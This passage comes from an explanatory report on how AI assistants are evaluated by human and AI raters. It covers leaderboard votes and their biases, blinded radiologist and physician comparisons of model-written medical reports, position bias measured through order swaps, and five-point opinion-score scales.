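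New votes don't help when a company has tailored a model to the voters. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reports that the ordinary version did much worse. Voters may have sincerely preferred the customised version, but its score did not apply to the model developers could download.

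Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The critics, quoted by Willison, said they began their study after submitting their own models, and Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. The operators have the better argument about how much luck affected the scores. The critics were right that readers needed to know which scores came from private tests, and the site has since changed its rules toward disclosing this.

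Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the current policy. Companies may still test several versions privately, but Arena now labels a model's pre-release score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. At least one model in every comparison must be publicly available. If a company puts a model on the leaderboard shortly before its general release, it must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. The rules still don't require Arena to publish how many private versions preceded each score, which readers would need to know to estimate the exaggeration.

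### SEAL Showdown and the model already in use

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, launched a rival leaderboard in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that its voters come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid but get free access to leading models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes voting in general chat and reports no results for images, but the leaderboard's design could suit an assistant that answers questions about pictures.

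Showdown users chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally offers a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, they see one answer from their current model and one from a different model, with both names hidden. After the vote, the site reveals the names and the conversation continues from the winning answer, or from the current model's answer if there is a tie. Voters therefore judge answers to questions that came up in ordinary use. About 60% of voters take part in three comparisons or fewer.

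This design may favour the current model, because the user chose it, may recognise its style, and has just read several of its answers. Scale AI adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model to allow for this. If being the current model added 0.2 to the log-odds, for example, that model would win 55% of votes against an equally strong rival, and the term would remove the extra 5 points on average. The report doesn't give the actual size of the effect. A single term can't fully correct the scores if users of one model are more loyal than users of another, or if people choose each model for the questions it handles best.

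Scale AI also adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Voters also tended to prefer the answer that loaded more slowly, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. That preference might not hold for people using smart glasses in a shop, who might be less patient.

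Arena has tried something similar since March 2026, turning 10% of its single-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. It found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers. In May it added a correction for this to its text, vision, search and document rankings, along with one for a bias towards the answer on the left. The changelog doesn't give the size of either bias. The company correction assumes that every company gains equally from an earlier conversation, which may not be true if some companies' models are easier to recognise than others.

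## Specialists comparing medical answers without knowing the source

Radiologists can usually check answers about a chest X-ray against the image, while voters on public sites often can't verify the answers they compare. Hospitals also keep the reports that other radiologists wrote about the same images. Several research groups have therefore shown specialists one X-ray with two reports, one by a model and one by a person, and asked which was better.

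### Two reports on one X-ray

Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, tested Flamingo-CXR, a Google model that writes chest X-ray reports. The raters were 16 certified radiologists in India. The X-rays came from intensive care patients in the United States and hospital inpatients in India. Two radiologists judged each case. Each saw a frontal X-ray and two reports, randomly labelled A and B. They could choose A, B or neither, and had to explain their choice.

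The model is three years old and its scores are out of date, but the ratings still show how much such a result depends on the cases and the way of counting. For the Indian X-rays, radiologists found the model's report at least as good as the original 60% of the time. The figure was over 85% for normal X-rays and little more than half for abnormal ones. A normal X-ray leaves little to write about, so two competent reports are often equivalent. The sample had 50 normal X-rays and 200 abnormal ones. With equal numbers of each, the same ratings would have given about 70%. For the American X-rays, of which about nine in ten were abnormal, the figure was 43%.

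The abstract gives a more flattering number. In over 60% of cases from each country, at least one of the two radiologists rated the model's report as highly as the original or higher. But two people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure, because a case counts against the model only if both choose the human report. The version later published in *Nature Medicine* also uses a generous measure. *ChestX-Transcribe* quotes its results as 56.1% for intensive care and 77.7% for other patients. According to the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, these are the percentages of cases in which at least half the raters found the model's report as good or better, so an evenly split panel counts as a success for the model.

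The radiologists often disagreed. Both preferred the human report for 38% of the abnormal American X-rays. Across all the American cases, raters preferred the human report 57% of the time. Two people choosing independently at that rate would both prefer it in 32% of cases, only slightly below the observed 38%.

In a separate task, the radiologists looked for errors in one report at a time, again without knowing who had written it. The table shows the average number of clinically significant errors per report.

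| X-rays | Model's reports | Human reports |
|---|---|---|
| United States, abnormal | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| India, abnormal | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| India, normal | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The human reports clearly weren't a perfect answer key, although some of the "errors" that raters marked in them may have been correct. The original radiologists had the patient's history and earlier scans, but the raters saw only one frontal image. If a report mentioned a change since the last X-ray, a rater couldn't confirm it and might mark it as wrong. Raters have the same problem when a reference photograph is incomplete. Mentioning a change could also suggest that a person wrote the report, unless the model had learned to imitate such remarks.

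### A newer study that allowed no ties

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, had five radiologists with 8 to 15 years' experience judge reports by Janus-Pro-CXR, a small model for chest X-rays. The radiologists had to choose one report from each pair without being told which came from a model. The table shows how often at least three of the five chose the report in the first column.

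| Report | Compared with | Cases | Majority preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro, before training on X-rays | Published report | 300 | 2.8% |
| ChatGPT 4o | Published report | 300 | 5.2% |
| Janus-Pro-CXR | Published report | 300 | 15.3% |
| Janus-Pro-CXR | Junior radiologist's draft | 296 | 30.4% |
| Junior radiologist using Janus-Pro-CXR | Junior radiologist's draft | 296 | 54.3% |

Janus-Pro-CXR did twice as well against junior radiologists' drafts as against published reports, which senior physicians had checked. Whether a model "matches radiologists" therefore depends on which radiologists it is compared with. These percentages also can't be compared with those for Flamingo-CXR, where a tie counted in the model's favour. Raters of Janus-Pro-CXR had to pick one report even when both were equally good, which presumably split such votes about evenly.

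The last row is weak evidence that the AI helped, because with 296 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 60%. The scores show the benefit more clearly. On a five-point scale, reports written with AI help averaged 4.36 and those written without it averaged 4.12. The assisted reports' scores also varied less (standard deviation 0.50 versus 0.80). The AI may have helped mainly by preventing bad reports, which the votes can't show.

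An earlier version of the study, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, measured agreement among the five raters with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. It ranged from 0.57 to 0.77. For *m* raters, the average correlation between two raters' rankings is

(*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

which here gives about 0.47 to 0.72. That is reasonable agreement, but a single radiologist's score would be an unreliable guide to another's.

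Two details of the blinding are unclear. The 2026 paper describes a random order for when raters judged the reports' style, but doesn't give the order for the preference votes. Raters also scored the models' reports against the published ones, which is hard to do without knowing which is which. If they did this before voting on the same cases, some may have remembered which report was published.

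### Giving text answers the same appearance

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) hid the source more carefully, in a study without images. They compared OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main set had 620 questions that doctors asked OpenEvidence in June 2026 and that a model then lightly reworded. The raters were 149 practising US physicians, each judging answers in their own specialty.

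For each question, the survey software picked two of the four systems at random, randomly chose which answer to show as A, and displayed both in the same format. Physicians compared the answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Each dimension had five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". No option was preselected, so a hurried rater couldn't record a tie without choosing it.

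The researchers excluded 18 ratings made in under ten seconds, which removes careless clicks but not skimming. The example pair printed in the paper has about 600 words and would take two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The median rating took 127 seconds, which suggests that few physicians looked anything up.

The main result is the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. The table shows this difference for accuracy, in percentage points.

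| Comparisons included | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (main result) | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Text with citations | +35.7 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −9.3 |
| System's answer was longer | +35.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | +6.1 |
| System's answer was shorter | +17.2 | −23.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 |
| Raters with OpenEvidence accounts | +33.8 | −21.4 | −5.8 | −4.4 |
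| Raters without accounts | +22.6 | −16.2 | −3.6 | −4.6 |

OpenEvidence also came first on the other four dimensions, but many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won 45% of the accuracy comparisons, lost 15% and tied 40%.

OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the raters, but the authors have no affiliation with the company, and the statistician analysed the data without knowing which system was which. A bigger concern is that the questions came from OpenEvidence's users, who may ask it the kinds of question it answers well. On 187 questions from HealthBench, a public collection, its win difference for accuracy fell to 14 points. The raters were also a small, self-selected group, since only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the survey.

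Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another June 2026 study, by Vishwanath and colleagues, found general models better than specialised tools. That study used questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system, and 12 clinicians scored the answers one at a time. In either study, the choice of questions could have favoured the systems that scored best.

### How an answer reveals its source

Identical formatting removes differences in fonts, colours, logos and how each product displays links, but not in how the systems organise an answer. In the printed example, one answer explains the blood tests a patient needs in full sentences, while the other is mostly a list of tests with short notes.

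Citations can also hint at which system wrote an answer, because systems cite different sources in different styles. Feng and colleagues therefore showed two-thirds of the physicians the text alone and the rest the text with citations. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was 11 points larger with citations, though the wording of the answers presumably didn't change. The citations may have revealed the source, made the answers look more trustworthy or helped physicians check them. OpenEvidence's lead in ease of checking was 26 points without citations and 60 with them, which is less suspicious because good citations do make checking easier.

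Physicians who saw only the text, without citations, still had to judge which answer had better sources, and they gave OpenEvidence a lead of 39 points. Some answers name guidelines in the text, which gave the physicians some evidence to use. Otherwise they were probably judging how authoritative the answer sounded.

Formatting can't hide length either. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, so a rater could have learned to recognize it. Length, or something correlated with it, also affected the ratings. All four systems had positive win differences for accuracy when their answers were longer, even though a short answer can be fully accurate.

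Changing the layout does not remove habitual phrasing, such as the "The image shows" openings in the VueBuds study. Having a model rewrite both answers in one style would remove many of these habits, but might also remove a useful caution or introduce a mistake. Some raters may even recognise their own phrasing. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists rated summaries they had written themselves. They slightly preferred their own to those of a custom model, while three other radiologists had no preference. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the four radiologists could easily have rated summaries written by other people instead.

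The best available check on whether raters recognised the clinical tools' answers is to compare raters who had OpenEvidence accounts with those who didn't. Account holders favoured OpenEvidence on accuracy by 34 points, and the other raters favoured it by 23. Account holders may have recognised its answers, or they may use it because they like that kind of answer. Recognition probably doesn't explain most of the lead, because raters without accounts preferred it too.

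### Asking raters to guess the source

A more direct check is to ask raters which system wrote which answer, which the VueBuds study did not do. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MedCaseAgent* with 32 clinicians experienced in reviewing medical case reports. Each clinician read five pairs of reports. One report in each pair was published, and the other was written by the startup PediaMed AI's system. The clinicians said which report they thought a language model had written and, separately, which was better.

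Of the 32 clinicians, 26 (81.3%) were right at most three times out of five. Five guesses can turn out right or wrong in 32 ways, of which five have four right and one has all five right. The probability that someone guessing at random gets at most three right is therefore

1 − (5 + 1)/32 = 26/32 = 81.25%

The result is exactly what guessing would produce, but this doesn't prove that the clinicians couldn't tell the reports apart. Even if each clinician were right 60% of the time, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that at least 26 of the 32 got three or fewer right. The total number of correct guesses out of 160 would be a more sensitive measure, because random guessing would rarely put it more than 8 percentage points from 50%, but the paper doesn't give that total.

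Counting only high scorers also misses people who are consistently wrong. Someone who gets all five wrong may have noticed a real difference between the two kinds of report but mixed up which author wrote which. Their votes could still favour one source throughout.

Chu and colleagues gave the same task to four language models, which on average identified the system's reports as generated 64% of the time. The models did better with reports by GPT-5.4 (70%) and by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B (87%). So the reports did contain clues, which the clinicians may have missed and regular users of these systems might notice.

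Bai and colleagues also tested whether radiologists could identify a report's source from its style, ignoring accuracy. The radiologists easily picked out reports by ChatGPT 4o and the original Janus-Pro, but found Janus-Pro-CXR's hard to tell from human ones. The researchers had trained Janus-Pro-CXR on reports from the same 27 hospitals that supplied the test cases, so it had presumably learned their style. The blinding therefore worked much better for Janus-Pro-CXR than for the other two models, which may explain some of its lead over ChatGPT 4o in the preference votes. However, ChatGPT 4o's average quality score of 1.70 out of 5 suggests that its reports had worse problems than style.

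A correct guess doesn't always mean that style revealed the source. If a radiologist attributes a report to a machine because it misses a broken rib, the guess follows from a sound judgment of the report's quality. Asking about style alone, as Bai and colleagues did, helps separate style from quality. Researchers could also look at guesses for pairs that raters called equally good, where success above 50% would point to style. Asking for guesses after all the preference votes is safer, because a rater who has just decided that report A came from a machine may then vote against it.

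### When a fluent answer is wrong

Specialist raters are most useful when an answer reads well but is wrong. Tanno and colleagues found that some of their model's reports missed mild fluid around a lung or miscounted a pacemaker's leads. A report that puts a shadow in the wrong lung reads as smoothly as a correct one, so someone who can't read the X-ray has no reason to doubt it.

Omissions are even harder for a layperson to notice. In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, two blinded readers judged reports on images of the heart's arteries. They found 76% of the model's reports usable, compared with 88% of those by the physicians who had done the procedures. The model's reports contained invented findings about as often as the physicians' (17% and 14%). Nearly all of the model's unusable reports had missed a serious narrowing near the start of a main artery.

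Lay raters are better judges than specialists of whether an answer is easy to follow. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, 314 patients compared ChatGPT-4's simplified versions of ten reports with radiologists' versions, in random order and without knowing the source. They preferred ChatGPT-4's version 63% of the time, and were more likely to prefer it when they found it easy to understand. Their preferences don't measure whether the simplified reports were still accurate. A panel of 20 physicians had assessed the reports beforehand. A study of this kind needs both groups, with separate questions for each.

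Ratings also depend on the rater's specialty. In Phadke and colleagues' study, radiologists strongly disliked a general model's summaries of cancer patients' CT scans, but the three oncologists had no significant preference. The oncologists may have missed errors that the radiologists saw, or the radiologists may have objected to things that made no difference to treatment. Some of the researchers work for Rad AI, a company that makes reporting software, so they had a commercial interest in the general model being rated poorly.

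Specialists also disagree with each other. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians who compared the same two answers agreed about 75% of the time, counting ratings within one step of each other on the five-point scale as agreement. Two people choosing at random would agree 52% of the time by that measure. In a large chest X-ray study covered by the systematic review, readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and only 73.3% of reports by radiologists.

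Where possible, studies should check specialists' opinions against better evidence. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) had three thoracic radiologists rate reports by a radiologist and five models for 478 emergency patients. It also compared the diagnoses with CT scans, most of them taken on the same day as the X-ray. A CT scan shows much that an X-ray can't, so it can reveal errors that all three raters missed.

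## Showing the same pair in both orders: how large position bias is in people

Showing raters the same two answers in both orders can reveal position bias, which is one reason they might prefer the wrong answer. This check needs no outside evidence, such as a CT scan showing that raters preferred the wrong report, because a judgement based only on the answers should stay the same after the swap. Most of the studies described so far shuffled their answers without measuring how much order mattered. Shuffling keeps position bias from favouring one assistant in the overall comparison, but the size of the bias still affects how many ratings a study needs and how far readers can trust its results for individual items.

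### The calculation for scores

An order swap gives two figures for system X's average lead over system Y: *s*₁ when X comes first and *s*₂ when Y does. As in the earlier model of a score, X's true lead *d* is their average, and the advantage *p* of coming first is half their difference:

*d* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2

*p* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/2

In an invented test, 80 people score two answers about a photograph of a bus timetable, 40 in each order.

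| Order | X's average | Y's average | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Y first | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

X's lead is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, and the advantage of coming first is (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2.

The two estimates are equally uncertain because they combine the same two numbers. If the gap between a rater's two scores has a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin of error on each estimate is about 0.26. X's lead is then just distinguishable from zero, but the position effect isn't. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 550 rated pairs, so a small study can easily miss a position bias large enough to explain the smaller differences it finds between assistants.

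The formulas assume that the same assistant's score is subtracted from the other's in both orders. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) used an order swap to check an AI judge of coding assistants, but in each run they recorded the lead of the assistant shown second over the one shown first. With that convention, half the sum of the two leads gives the order effect, and half the difference gives the gap between the assistants.

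### The calculation for votes

For votes, the Bradley–Terry model needs one more term. Let *a* and *b* again be the strengths of models A and B, and let *h* be the advantage of coming first. If *P* is the probability that A wins when it comes first, then

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* − *b* + *h*

When B comes first, the right-hand side becomes *a* − *b* − *h*. If the models are equally strong and the first answer wins 55% of the time,

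*h* = ln(0.55/0.45) = ln 1.22 ≈ 0.20

That is about 35 points on the chess-style rating scale that voting sites use, nearly four times the leader's 9-point margin on Arena's vision leaderboard in March 2026.

The same halving works for unequal models if it is done with log-odds instead of percentages. Suppose X wins 70% of votes when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41. Half their sum is 0.63, so X would win about 65% of votes if order had no effect. Half their difference is 0.22, which is *h*.

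### A changed verdict may just be chance

A rater who prefers X in one order and Y in the other is inconsistent, but doesn't necessarily favour one side. In this invented example, two raters each judge 100 pairs in both orders, with no ties allowed.

| Choices across the two orders | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer both times | 70 | 70 |
| Whichever answer came first, both times | 15 | 28 |
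| Whichever answer came second, both times | 15 | 2 |
| Share of all votes won by the first answer | 50% | 63% |

Both raters give the same verdict in both orders for 70% of pairs. When Rater 1's verdict changes, it favours the first answer as often as the second, as would be expected from uncertainty about close pairs. Rater 2's changes nearly always favour the first answer, which is position bias. The first answer's share of the votes is 50% plus half the gap between the two middle rows.

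Consistency alone is a poor measure of bias. Suppose two answers are equally good and a rater picks whichever is shown first 55% of the time. Over both orders, that rater will pick the answer shown first twice in about 30% of pairs and the answer shown second twice in 20%. The rater will pick the same answer both times in 49.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for a rater tossing a fair coin. The bias lowers consistency by only half a percentage point, but it makes picking the first position twice 10 points more common than picking the second position twice.

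As with WildVision's totals, an even split can hide biases that cancel out. Repeating some pairs in the same order would help to detect them. If verdicts change in 20% of those repeats and in 35% of repeats with the order swapped, order probably accounts for the extra 15 percentage points. *Language Model Council* (2024) repeats pairs in both orders to allow for chance inconsistency in AI judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues also measured separately how consistent verdicts were when pairs were repeated and when they were swapped. They concluded from more than 150,000 judgements by 15 AI judges that position bias was not due to chance.

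Repeating a pair is harder with people because they may remember their first verdict. A study can instead show each person only one order and compare the groups, as in the timetable example. This measures the net bias, but not how consistent each person is. Any study that randomizes the order for each rater and records it can report the net bias without collecting extra ratings.

### PARIKSHA: flipped pairs in ten Indian languages

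The largest of the tests on people is *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which compared 30 language models on questions about health, finance and local culture in ten Indian languages. The raters were native speakers employed by KARYA, a company that provides digital work in India. They saw a question and two unlabelled answers on a smartphone, chose A, B or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason for their choice. Three people judged each pair. The majority choice became the result, and if all three disagreed, the pair counted as a tie.

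Watts and colleagues showed each model equally often as A and as B. They also repeated 10% of the pairs, about 1,970, with the answers in reverse order. On average, the verdict on the repeated pair matched the original more than 90% of the time, and raters showed no particular preference for A or B overall. They conclude that position bias was very low.

The figures support that conclusion. If fewer than 10% of verdicts changed, the first answer would have won at most about 55% of the time, even if every change favoured it. Pairs of raters also agreed only moderately, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). At that level, two separate panels of three would probably match no more than 85 to 90% of the time even if order had no effect. A match rate above 90% therefore suggests that order had little effect, unless the same people judged both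 copies and remembered their choices.

Many of the pairs were probably easy to judge, too. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that performed badly in these languages, and some of the answers were gibberish. A rater can easily pick a sensible answer over nonsense, whichever comes first. Position bias might be larger in a comparison of two leading models.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), an earlier comparison of 12 models, found instead that the order of answers affected the decisions of both human and AI judges. The human judges included crowdworkers and experts, and the crowdworkers tended not to check facts. People who don't check an answer's content may rely more on its length, tone or position on the screen.

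### Reversed pairs on Mechanical Turk

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested individual people rather than panels. They recruited 75 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and divided them into 25 groups of three. Each group received one question with a reference answer and compared 15 pairs of models' answers to it, each shown in both orders, for a total of 30 comparisons. Workers had to choose A or B and could not call a tie.

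The researchers counted a judgement as biased if a worker chose the first answer in both orders, or the second in both. They calculated a rate for each direction and published only the larger, which was 20% for people. The rate for random choices was 24 to 25%, since someone tossing a coin would pick the first answer in both orders a quarter of the time. Koo and colleagues conclude that people are biased, but less so than the AI judges on average.

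The 20% figure doesn't show that people favoured either side. If the unpublished rate was also close to 20%, workers changed their minds often but had no overall preference for a position. If it was close to zero, nearly all the changes favoured the same position. Without the unpublished rate, the favoured position's share of the votes could be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

The design may also have made workers look more consistent than they were. Each worker saw every pair twice within a set of 30 comparisons on the same question, so some must have recognised a reversed pair and repeated their earlier choice.

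### Copilot Arena: the top suggestion wins 86% of the time

The strongest order effect comes from people at work rather than hired raters. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a code editor extension that shows two models' suggestions for continuing a program, one above the other, in random order and at the same moment. The programmer accepts the top one with Tab or the bottom one with Shift+Tab, or ignores both and keeps typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote.

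Of 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, 86% went to the suggestion shown on top, which makes the position term ln(0.86/0.14), or about 1.8. The published strengths of the best and worst of the ten models differ by only 0.22, so a suggestion's position affected votes far more than which model wrote it.

Chi and colleagues checked whether users were pressing Tab automatically. The median user took 6 seconds to accept a top suggestion and 9 seconds to accept a bottom one, so they concluded that the choice was deliberate. But 6 seconds is also enough time to read the top suggestion, find it good enough and never look at the other. That is a sensible way for a programmer to work, but the resulting vote doesn't compare the two models.

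An earlier report from Arena, when the top suggestion's share was 82%, fits this explanation. It gives acceptance rates by position for two of the models:

| Model | Accepted when on top | Accepted when at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% |
| Gemini Flash | 85.0% | 12.8% |

The models do almost equally well on top, but Sonnet does nearly twice as well as Gemini Flash at the bottom. Users who accepted the bottom suggestion had presumably read both, so quality had more influence on their choice. The table also shows that a single position term can't describe the bias exactly, because moving from the middle to the top adds about 1.5 to Sonnet's log-odds and 1.8 to Gemini Flash's.

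### Why the estimates differ so much

The next table shows the three studies on the same scale. The ranges for the first two are the limits calculated above, which don't account for ties.

| Study | What people compared | Ties allowed? | Favoured position's share | Position term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts and colleagues | Answers to open questions | Yes | 50–55% | 0–0.2 |
| Koo and colleagues | Answers, with a reference to check against | No | 50–60% | 0–0.4 |
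| Chi and colleagues | Code suggestions | No | 86% | 1.8 |

(WildVision's left-hand answers won 50.8% of decided votes, which gives a position term of about 0.03.)

The difference in purpose probably explains most of the contrast. KARYA's workers had to give a reason aloud and took about five minutes over each judgement, while the programmers wanted to get on with their code. People hired to rate an assistant's answers are more like KARYA's workers, so the 86% is a poor guide to a questionnaire. It's a better guide to what would happen if an assistant offered ordinary users two answers and counted whichever they tapped.

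In the model, position also matters more when the two answers are close in quality. A position term of 0.2 raises an evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, but raises a strong favourite's chance only from 90% to just under 92%. Shi and colleagues also found that the quality gap between answers strongly affected position bias in AI judges, while length affected it only weakly. Length could affect position bias more in people, because they get tired. Chi and colleagues found that users took longer to choose the bottom suggestion when the two were similar.

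Allowing ties can hide a bias or prevent it. Suppose 20 out of 100 pairs are too close to call, and raters who are forced to choose always pick the first answer for those pairs. The first answer then wins 60% of all votes. If raters can declare a tie instead, it wins half of the remaining 80 and the bias disappears. This is a good reason to offer ties, but it makes bias figures from studies with and without ties hard to compare. In an extreme case, Koo and colleagues let AI judges declare ties, and one small model, Vicuna, did so 99% of the time. Its measured order bias fell from 32% to zero because it almost never chose between the answers.

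The display also affects how people read. Workers in Koo and colleagues' study clicked to reveal answer A and then answer B, so the second answer was fresh in their minds when they chose. Copilot Arena's users saw both suggestions at once and could stop after the first. Revealing answers one after another might favour the second, while showing them in a stacked list might favour the first, but neither study varied the display to test this. The direction of the bias isn't fixed, since the second answer has the advantage in HelpSteer2, a public collection of human ratings of text answers.

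No published study seems to have swapped answer order for people judging answers about images, or for people scoring from 1 to 5. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* swaps the order of paired images, but its evaluators are all models. In the closest study of scoring, by Zouhar and colleagues, translators' marks out of 100 hardly varied with position. We can therefore only guess at the order bonus in the VueBuds ratings, though an effect close to Copilot Arena's seems unlikely when raters have to score both answers.

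### What a random order doesn't cure

Randomising the order stops position bias from favouring one system on average, but the bias still adds noise to individual ratings. For scores, this noise is usually small. In the timetable example, a position effect of 0.2 adds less than 3% to the variance of a rater's score gap.

Copilot Arena lost much more information to position bias. When the top suggestion wins 86% of the time, a difference in strength between two models changes their win rates only about half as much as it would without the bias. An analysis that ignores position then needs about four times as many votes to measure that difference equally well. Chi and colleagues recorded which suggestion was on top but fitted their ranking without a position term. By this calculation, their 11,604 votes were about as informative as 2,700 unbiased ones. Including the term would have roughly doubled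 both that number and the estimated gaps between models, which the bias had compressed.

With few raters, position bias can also remain in the results for single items, even if each rater gets a fresh random order. Four raters split evenly between the two orders only 3/8 of the time. If all four see X first, X's lead on that item is too high by the full position effect.

Apart from position bias, earlier items can affect how a rater scores later ones. After a superb answer, a rater may mark the next one harshly by contrast, or may stay in a generous mood. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) cites research on such effects in judging synchronised swimming and the *Idol* singing contests, including the 2010 paper "Last shall be first".

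Pairing answers removes carryover that shifts both scores equally, but not carryover that affects only one system, such as a rater's distrust of an assistant that has just miscounted paintbrushes. Only two questions follow the paintbrush question in the printed VueBuds form. If it had come first, the same mistake could have affected the scores on 16 others. Carryover can also depend on position, as when a rater who has chosen the left-hand answer four times in a row feels that they should choose the right-hand one next.

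Shuffling the questions separately for each rater keeps the result from depending on where one bad answer falls in the form. It does not remove the carryover, so a system with occasional glaring failures may still lose marks on the questions that follow them. But it lets researchers measure this effect by comparing a system's scores on an item straight after one of its failures with its scores on the same item in other positions.

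### How AI judges compare

Position bias varies even more among AI judges than among these groups of people. In Koo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 chose the answer shown first in both orders 17% of the time and the one shown second in both orders 6% of the time, which gives the first position about 55% of the votes. A small model called Baize chose the answer shown second in both orders 95% of the time. These models are old, but Kassis (2026, *mimeo*) had four current models judge every pair in both orders and found that their verdicts often changed after the swap.

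Podivilov and colleagues' judge was much less affected by order. Its order effect never exceeded 0.04, while the gaps it found between a strong and a weak coding assistant ranged from 0.37 to 0.51. Before comparing two assistants, it received a separate written review of each, which the researchers believe reduces position bias. Human raters could similarly make notes on each answer before choosing. However, the figures are averages over many tasks, so opposite biases on different tasks could have cancelled out.

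Position bias can also affect scoring scales. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the scores in a five-point rubric and found that AI judges favoured certain positions in the list, though the direction varied by model. Balancing the order offset this bias, but it clearly improved agreement with human ratings only for the judges with the strongest bias.

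## Scores, choices and claims that two systems are equal

Telephone engineers used five-point scales long before AI assistants existed. They played sentences to listeners and asked them to rate how the line sounded. Video researchers adopted the method, and the VueBuds raters used a version of it with different labels. Researchers have long disagreed about what an average of such ratings means, and this disagreement matters for claims that two assistants are equally good.

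### From telephone lines to assistants

The ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (P.800, 1996) is still in force. Its 1993 predecessor of the same title already included "absolute category rating", in which listeners hear one sample at a time and assign it to a category. NTIA's *listening experiment archive*, from a US telecommunications agency, describes a typical experiment. Between 20 and 100 people listen in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes and rate each sample excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. Afterwards, the researchers convert these words to the numbers 5 to 1 and calculate the mean opinion score.

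The P.910 standard applies the same method to video, and the ITU approved its latest edition in July 2026. The scale is now common enough that Pinson, in *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*, analysed 89 datasets that used it for speech, images and video.

Engineers could also compare samples directly. The main change in P.800 was a new annex on "comparison category rating", in which listeners hear two versions and rate one against the other. FORCE Technology's *ITU-T P.800 methods* describes a seven-point scale for this. The VueBuds form combines elements of the two methods, because raters saw two answers together but scored each separately.

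The words on the VueBuds scale also differ from the usual ones, which Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, give as follows:

| Score | Usual label | VueBuds label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excellent | Excellent |
| 4 | Good | Very good |
| 3 | Fair | Good |
| 2 | Poor | Fair |
| 1 | Bad | Poor |

The VueBuds scale has three labels from "good" upward, and the usual scale has two. A rater who thinks an answer is good, and goes by the word, gives it a 3 on one scale and a 4 on the other. The earbuds' average of 3.33 therefore means a little better than good, whereas on the usual scale it would mean a little better than fair. Kim and colleagues didn't invent their labels. A review from 2014, *QoE Modelling, Measurement and Prediction*, gives the same five as typical. They leave more room to separate good answers from very good ones, and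 less room to separate the bad from the dreadful, which is a reasonable trade for products that mostly work. (If raters saw labels only at the two ends, the difference comes down to whether a 1 is called "poor" or "bad".)

### Can anyone average "fair" and "very good"?

The same 2014 review argues against averaging ratings at all. "Fair" is better than "poor" and worse than "good", but nobody knows by how much. The numbers 1 to 5 therefore give only an order, while an average treats every step as equally large.

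Two answers can tie only because the numbers on the rating scale are evenly spaced. In an invented example, a hundred people rate two answers on the VueBuds scale. All of them call answer A "good", while half call answer B "fair" and half call it "very good". With the usual scores of 2 for "fair", 3 for "good" and 4 for "very good", both answers average 3.0. But suppose people feel the step from "fair" to "good" is twice as large as the step from "good" to "very good". Keeping "fair" at 2 and "very good" at 4 then puts "good" at about 3.3, so A scores higher. If the second step is twice as large as the first, "good" falls at about 2.7 and B scores higher.

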